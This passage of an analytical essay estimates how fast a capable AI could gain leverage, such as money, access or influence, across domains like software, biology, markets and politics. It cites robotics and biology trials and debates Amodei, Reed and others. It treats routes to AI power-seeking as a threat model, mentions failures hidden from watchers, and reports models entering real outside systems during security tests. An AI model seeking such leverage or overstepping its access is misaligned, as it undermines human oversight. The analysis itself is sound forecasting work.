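A language model can also advise a person and leave the physical work to them. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, split at random into two teams and tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, and the other had only the internet. On the four programming tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. Only the team with Claude made substantial progress towards getting the dog to fetch the ball by itself.

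With only one team on each side, the difference could partly reflect who was on which team. Chance matters less in the second phase, in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the same robot without a human team (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026, *Project Fetch*). It completed the four tasks in an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three runs. The researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. Ilie and colleagues attribute this improvement to general progress rather than a concerted effort on robotics.

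Those four tasks were mostly about software, such as getting data from the dog's camera and other sensors. When it had to fetch the ball, Opus 4.7 got the dog behind the ball but couldn't control the push well enough to bring it back. The human teams' programs had failed in the same way, although people using a hand-held controller could nudge the ball back after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that worked. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could probably write one too with more time and better supporting software.

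In laboratory work, a person has to do more of the job by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of basic biology tasks. Some could use language models and the internet, while the others could use only the internet. About 5% of those with the models completed the core series, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

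Those percentages represent only nine people in total, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and newer models may give better advice. But more than 90% of the people who could ask a model for help still didn't finish, so its advice didn't make up for their lack of practice.

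## How quickly could a capable AI gain leverage where it has no data?

A capable AI could probably gain leverage within hours or days in a domain where it can test its ideas in software. It would more likely need months or years where each test involves living things, public institutions or large numbers of people. Leverage is the ability to bring about large effects in a domain, through money, access, influence or physical means. Gaining it takes more than knowing how a place works, since other people may also have to lend the AI money, give it access or approve its requests.

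### Rounds of trial

If a learner has to find things out by trial, the time it takes is roughly

$$T \approx R \times L$$

Here $R$ is the number of rounds that must run in sequence, because each depends on the results of the last, and $L$ is the length of a round. Trials within a round can run at the same time if there are enough copies of the learner and enough places to test.

Ten copies of an AI working in parallel can run 100 trials in ten rounds of ten. If each round takes a second, as it might in software, they finish in ten seconds. If each round takes a week, as it might when cells have to grow in a dish, they finish in ten weeks. One copy running one trial at a time would then need 100 weeks, nearly two years.

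More copies can save more time, but the number of trials rises steeply. If each round has two possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next round, the copies could run the first round and both versions of the second at once, then discard the one they didn't need. Doing this for every pair of rounds takes five weeks and 150 trials. Running every possible version of all ten rounds at once would take one week and 10,230 trials.

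General ability can reduce the number of rounds without adding trials. With the 16 circuit breakers, a newcomer who keeps halving the remaining group needs four tests and has to see each result before choosing the next. The newcomer could instead number the breakers from 0 to 15, write each number as four binary digits, and run one test per digit, switching off only the breakers that have a 1 in that position. The lamp goes out if the kitchen breaker's number has a 1 there, so the four results give its number. No test depends on another's result, so four people in four identically wired flats could run all four tests in a single round.

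In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to take in information and act roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. If a researcher grows cells for a week in each experiment, then spends a week working out what to do next, ten rounds take 20 weeks. A reasoner 100 times faster would still need just over ten weeks, because the cells would grow no faster. If waiting takes up a share $w$ of the original time, faster thinking alone can speed up the work by at most a factor of $1/w$.

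A capable AI usually can't shorten a round of testing except by inventing a quicker test. Amodei suggests that AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. Someone would still have to check the new test against the old one, which takes at least one slow round.

Running more copies of the AI doesn't help if there is only one of the thing it needs to test. A million copies can't run a million separate trials on a country's currency. And when trials can do harm, running them in parallel hurts more people before anyone sees a result.

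### Getting local knowledge from others

An AI can skip many trials if somebody has already run them and kept records. Amodei says current systems read a page in a couple of seconds. At that speed, one copy could read 100,000 pages of a company's files in about 56 hours, and a hundred copies could do it in about half an hour. The copies would then have to combine what they had read and notice which parts mattered. Agents have often failed to do this even with much shorter documents.

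The records may also leave out the work itself. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that people have written descriptions of most jobs and advice about them, but haven't recorded the steps they took. Programming is an exception, because the code is the work. Reed compares learning other jobs from text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. For example, Claude can write persuasive advice about the board game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it.

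Hiring people fills some of these gaps. An AI could pay an electrician to trace the breakers, or a lawyer who already knows how the local court works. People and companies can also do things an AI generally can't legally do in its own name, such as hold a medical licence or enter into a contract. But people answer at human speed and may be unable to put what they know into words. They also have their own aims, as Cortés's allies did, and a newcomer can't easily tell a good adviser from a bad one.

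Buying data works only if somebody has collected it. Reed thinks organisations with detailed records of real work have much more bargaining power than they realise. A company can also create new records by filming skilled workers, but a recording doesn't show what would have happened if the workers had acted differently. For example, a file of a thousand successful negotiations doesn't show which lower offers the other side would have accepted.

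Simulation can replace local trials if the rules are known, as they were for AlphaZero. But a simulated customer has only the preferences its designer gave it.

Copies of a model can also pool their experience. If a thousand copies each spend a day in a different office, together they have about as many days of office work as a person gets in four years. However, these are all first days, so none of the copies has seen what happens when a customer returns angry after six months. Much of what each copy learned applies only to its own office, and clients may not allow the copies to share the rest.

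Trust is hard to get by any of these routes. A company can lend an AI its reputation, so that customers deal with the AI from the first day, but the company will probably stop if the AI makes a serious mistake. Keeping that trust depends partly on local knowledge, because the AI has to know what customers would consider a serious mistake.

### What is more intelligence worth?

Amodei suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task. More intelligence can help little when something else is lacking, just as another pilot adds little to an air force that has run out of planes. He rejects two extreme views: that a superintelligence would transform the world within days, and that shortages of data and social obstacles would keep it from adding much.

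He lists five things that can hold intelligence back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of systems such as chaotic ones, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. A simple formula of a kind that economists use shows how the returns might run out:

$$Y = \frac{2PI}{P + I}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $P$ is physical capacity, such as laboratories and machines, and $I$ is intelligence. If $P$ and $I$ both equal 1 today, $Y$ is also 1. With physical capacity unchanged, ten times as much intelligence raises output to about 1.8, and no amount of intelligence can raise it above 2. This ceiling exists because, in this formula, intelligence is a poor substitute for physical capacity. If they were good substitutes, output could grow without limit as intelligence increased.

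Against such a ceiling, Amodei argues that intelligence can eventually raise $P$ as well, by designing better equipment and finding ways around other obstacles. He predicts that powerful AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. His main reason is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress. The same people often make several of them, which suggests that these discoveries depend more on skill than on luck. Many of them also don't depend on one another, so many projects could run at once. Even if each project took as long as before, many more would finish each year.

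Amodei is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. Both would require progress at least 100 times as fast as today's, but the two views are consistent if every project takes a few years however clever the researchers are. Almost nothing could then finish in the first year, while a huge number of parallel projects could finish by the tenth.

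One of Amodei's examples, the gene-editing tool CRISPR, supports his argument less well than it seems to. CRISPR comes from a defence system in bacteria. Amodei says biologists knew of this system from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could repurpose it. In the 1980s, though, they had only noticed strange repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. Experiments published in 2007 confirmed that bacteria use these sequences against viruses. Cleverer biologists might have done those experiments sooner, but they couldn't have skipped them. Repeated success by the same people may also partly reflect better laboratories and funding.

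Cotton-Barratt, who applied the distinction between crystallised and fluid intelligence to machines, describes a loop that could drive such progress. A system thinks with the knowledge it has, tries something, observes the result and stores what it learned, so it starts the next round knowing more. AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, improved in this way. Language models in early 2025 struggled to do so because they lacked clear feedback and had too many possibilities to search.

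On this account, AI could transform the world without reasoning much better than people do, if enough copies kept producing and storing knowledge. Even a superintelligence would keep using stored knowledge, because working everything out again each time would be wasteful. This is plausible, but knowledge can't accumulate faster than the slowest step in producing it allows, and in an unfamiliar domain that step is often waiting for results.

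### Does skill require deployment?

Reed thinks AI systems in an isolated data centre won't become superintelligent in every domain soon after they automate AI research, though many people expect automated AI research to have that result. Reed's reason is that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and an isolated AI would have no real customers, voters or patients to practise on. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, since even a learner that needs a thousandth of the usual data still needs some.

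The isolated AI would also have trouble telling whether it was improving. It could measure itself only against tests, and a high score on a test of political skill doesn't mean a model could win an election. The title of Reed's essay refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful when people make it their target. One of his examples is the software fixes that passed automated tests but failed the maintainers' review.

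*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a similar example from medicine. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its developer tested it internally, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases.

Reed's most ambitious argument, though he is less sure of it, is that some of what a seller needs to know doesn't exist until buyers face an actual choice, so no simulator could contain it. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge of local needs and circumstances is scattered among millions of people, and that prices bring it together. Reed's experience with *Twilight Imperium*, a twelve-hour board game, illustrates the problem. He plans his strategy for weeks, but within about five minutes of play the game no longer resembles his plan.

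Amodei reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber may now hold enough data to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. If so, one organisation can hold much of the knowledge that Hayek thought was scattered. But these companies got their data by serving customers, so Reed could still be right about where such data has to come from.

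The results from hidden-rule games and household robots both count against Reed's broader claim about practice. The best models now do well in private games they have never seen, and robots trained in many other places coped with unfamiliar homes. Practice in enough varied environments can apparently replace a lot of practice in a new one.

Reed anticipated part of this objection. An AI might develop such a good learning method in the data centre that it could learn everything else within moments of leaving. He doubts that the AI could tell good methods from bad ones without testing them on a varied set of real problems. The hidden-rule games suggest that invented problems are enough for some purposes. But the games have fixed goals, and nobody in them changes their mind, so a method that works there might fail in an election campaign.

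Reed's argument is about an isolated AI, but businesses already use the leading models, which gives their developers at least some of the signals he describes. He suggests that AI companies might enter industries one at a time and run whole businesses to collect the data. On his view, an AI could still gain leverage in a new industry, but only as quickly as its developer could put it to work there.

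Clifford Sosin draws a similar line in the essay *Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That*. According to Sébastien's *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, Sosin thinks reasoning fills the gaps between known facts. It does this well in law, programming and mathematics, where the rules are consistent. In biology, materials and economies, somebody has to run the experiment or build the prototype. Sosin still expects AI to have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, though not overnight.

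The distinction is less clear than this suggests. Law has written rules, but a lawyer also has to predict how judges and opponents will act. In some parts of biology, a computer can replace experiments. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of many proteins accurately enough that researchers often don't need to measure them. But it learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about fifty years. Those measurements gave it enough data to predict many of the missing structures, and Sosin says reasoning can fill gaps in this way.

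### Could a superintelligence need far fewer experiments?

Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, summarises what he calls the "superintelligence perspective". Its supporters expect AI to automate AI research within a few years and quickly produce systems far more capable than any person. They expect these systems to transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity took decades. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss this view as charlatanism.

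If trials are slow, such a fast transformation is possible only if a superintelligence needs very few of them. Some people argue that it would, because the known laws of physics fit on a postcard and calculation could in principle answer most other questions about the physical world, so experiments only save computing time. But calculation can't settle facts that the laws leave open, as the earlier discussion of laws and accidents showed. For example, someone who knew only physics wouldn't know that dogs exist or which drugs poison them.

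A more careful version of the argument accepts that a superintelligence would need data but holds that human habits don't show how much. People differ greatly in ability although their brains are about the same size and use about the same power. It would be a strange coincidence if the best human scientists were already close to the limit. By contrast, Chollet has suggested that intelligence is a conversion ratio with a best possible value, so improving it is like making a ball rounder, and at some point further improvement makes little difference. He accepts that people haven't reached that point, and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and memory.

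Nobody knows how close human biologists are to the minimum number of experiments, but the gap could matter a great deal. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years because it requires five successive two-year studies. A reasoner who needed only two of them would finish in four years. Patients would benefit enormously, but this would still be far too slow for a transformation within months. In software, going from ten one-second rounds to four saves six seconds. The number of experiments a superintelligence could skip therefore matters most in domains where experiments are slow, which is also where that number is hardest to test.

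*Limits to Learning* argues the opposite, that a lack of data is an almost insurmountable obstacle for any single mind. Self-play gave machines nearly unlimited data about Go, but nothing similar exists for the real world. On this view, an AI would have to try and conspicuously fail before it could do something unprecedented, such as taking over the world.

The essay uses the Moon landings as evidence, since astronauts trained exhaustively in simulators and engineers had the money to build rockets that failed. The landings do show how much practice a new achievement can take. But the first attempt to land people on the Moon succeeded, because most of the failures had happened earlier, in simulators or on parts of the task. An AI could also practise parts of a plan separately, and many of its failures might look like ordinary mistakes or happen where nobody was watching. So it's reasonable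 to expect failures before success, but risky to assume people would recognise them as a warning.

### How fast can organisations change?

Even after an AI has learned what to do, people may still have to change how they work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

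Kapoor and colleagues think the discussion should continue after someone finds a bottleneck. If AI sped up drug discovery and left clinical trials as the slow step, for instance, they would ask how to make the trials faster, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer models or reforming the regulator.

They unfairly place forecasts like Amodei's among views that often ignore such bottlenecks, though his essay discusses clinical trials at length. He thinks trials are slow mostly because many drugs barely work, so detecting the benefit takes a large study. The coin formula supports him, because halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. Better drugs would therefore need shorter trials, provided the benefit also appears quickly. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks about two months would have been possible.

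The best reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that an AI doesn't always need existing organisations to change. A new company can use AI in most roles from the start and compete with established companies. A small group could also use AI to gain a great deal of leverage long before most hospitals or schools had adopted it. Their argument is stronger about benefits that need widespread adoption than about how soon one AI system, or the people who control it, could become powerful.

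### Four features of a domain

These disagreements arise partly because people have different domains in mind. An AI will usually gain leverage faster where it knows the rules, gets quick feedback, can undo its errors and faces nobody who adapts or resists. Known rules let it practise in simulation, and quick feedback shortens each round. If it can undo errors, people are more likely to let it run many trials. If others adapt, what it learned in one round may no longer be true in the next.

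| Domain | Known rules? | Time to feedback | Can errors be undone? | Do others adapt or resist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | Seconds to hours | Yes | No |
| Codebreaking | Usually | Seconds | Yes | Only by changing the code |
| Software | Mostly | Seconds to days | On a private copy | Sometimes |
| Markets | Partly | Seconds to years | Rarely | Yes |
| Biology | Partly | Hours to years | In a dish, but often not in a patient | Germs and tumours do |
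| Politics | Only the formal ones | Days to years | Rarely | Yes |

Mathematics is the easiest of these domains for a newcomer. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had been unable to solve since the 1930s. But a proof gives little leverage unless something outside mathematics depends on the result.

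Breaking a code usually gives leverage, because whoever breaks it can read what it protects. A codebreaker can test guesses on a copy of the message without anyone noticing, but the message has to be long enough to rule out wrong readings. If each letter stands for another letter, there are about $4 \times 10^{26}$ possible keys, or 88 bits. Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s implies that each letter of ordinary English rules out about 3.2 bits' worth of keys, so about 28 letters are usually enough to leave one sensible reading. With a much shorter message, several readings fit, and no codebreaker, however intelligent, can tell which is right. If the sender used a random key as long as the message and never reused it, every reading of that length fits.

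Software is nearly as easy when an agent has its own copy of a program, which it can break and restore repeatedly. A live system is harder because it has real users and an owner who may fight back. During security tests in 2026, models from several companies entered real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) found that Anthropic's models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. An agent can therefore gain access to a software system before it understands where it is.

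Markets give feedback within seconds, but most of it is noise. Suppose a trading strategy earns 5% a year more than a safe investment on average, while its yearly results typically vary by 20 percentage points. To be reasonably confident that the profit isn't luck, a trader might want the average to be at least twice its margin of error, which takes

$$\left(\frac{2 \times 20}{5}\right)^2 = 64$$

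years. A strategy that makes thousands of small, independent trades a day can prove itself much sooner. But competitors may copy it, and large trades move prices against the trader, so a strategy that works with $10,000 may fail with $10 billion. An AI could still make money quickly by selling its work. That depends less on predicting prices, and many customers can check what they are buying.

The time experiments take varies most in biology. Some bacteria divide every twenty minutes, while a study of whether a drug delays dementia may take years. An AI could therefore learn a lot about bacteria in a month and almost nothing new about ageing in people. Amodei warns that fast-evolving germs, such as drug-resistant strains in hospitals, could be especially hard to treat because they adapt to each new treatment.

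Politics scores badly on all four features. The written rules cover how to count votes but not why people will follow a leader. A campaign can test slogans on thousands of people in a day, but it learns only at the election whether those tests measured the right thing. Opponents respond to whatever works, and voters may not forgive a serious mistake. An AI also can't stand for office. It would probably gain influence sooner by advising someone in power, who has the standing and local experience it lacks. Its influence would then depend on that person continuing to listen and staying in office.
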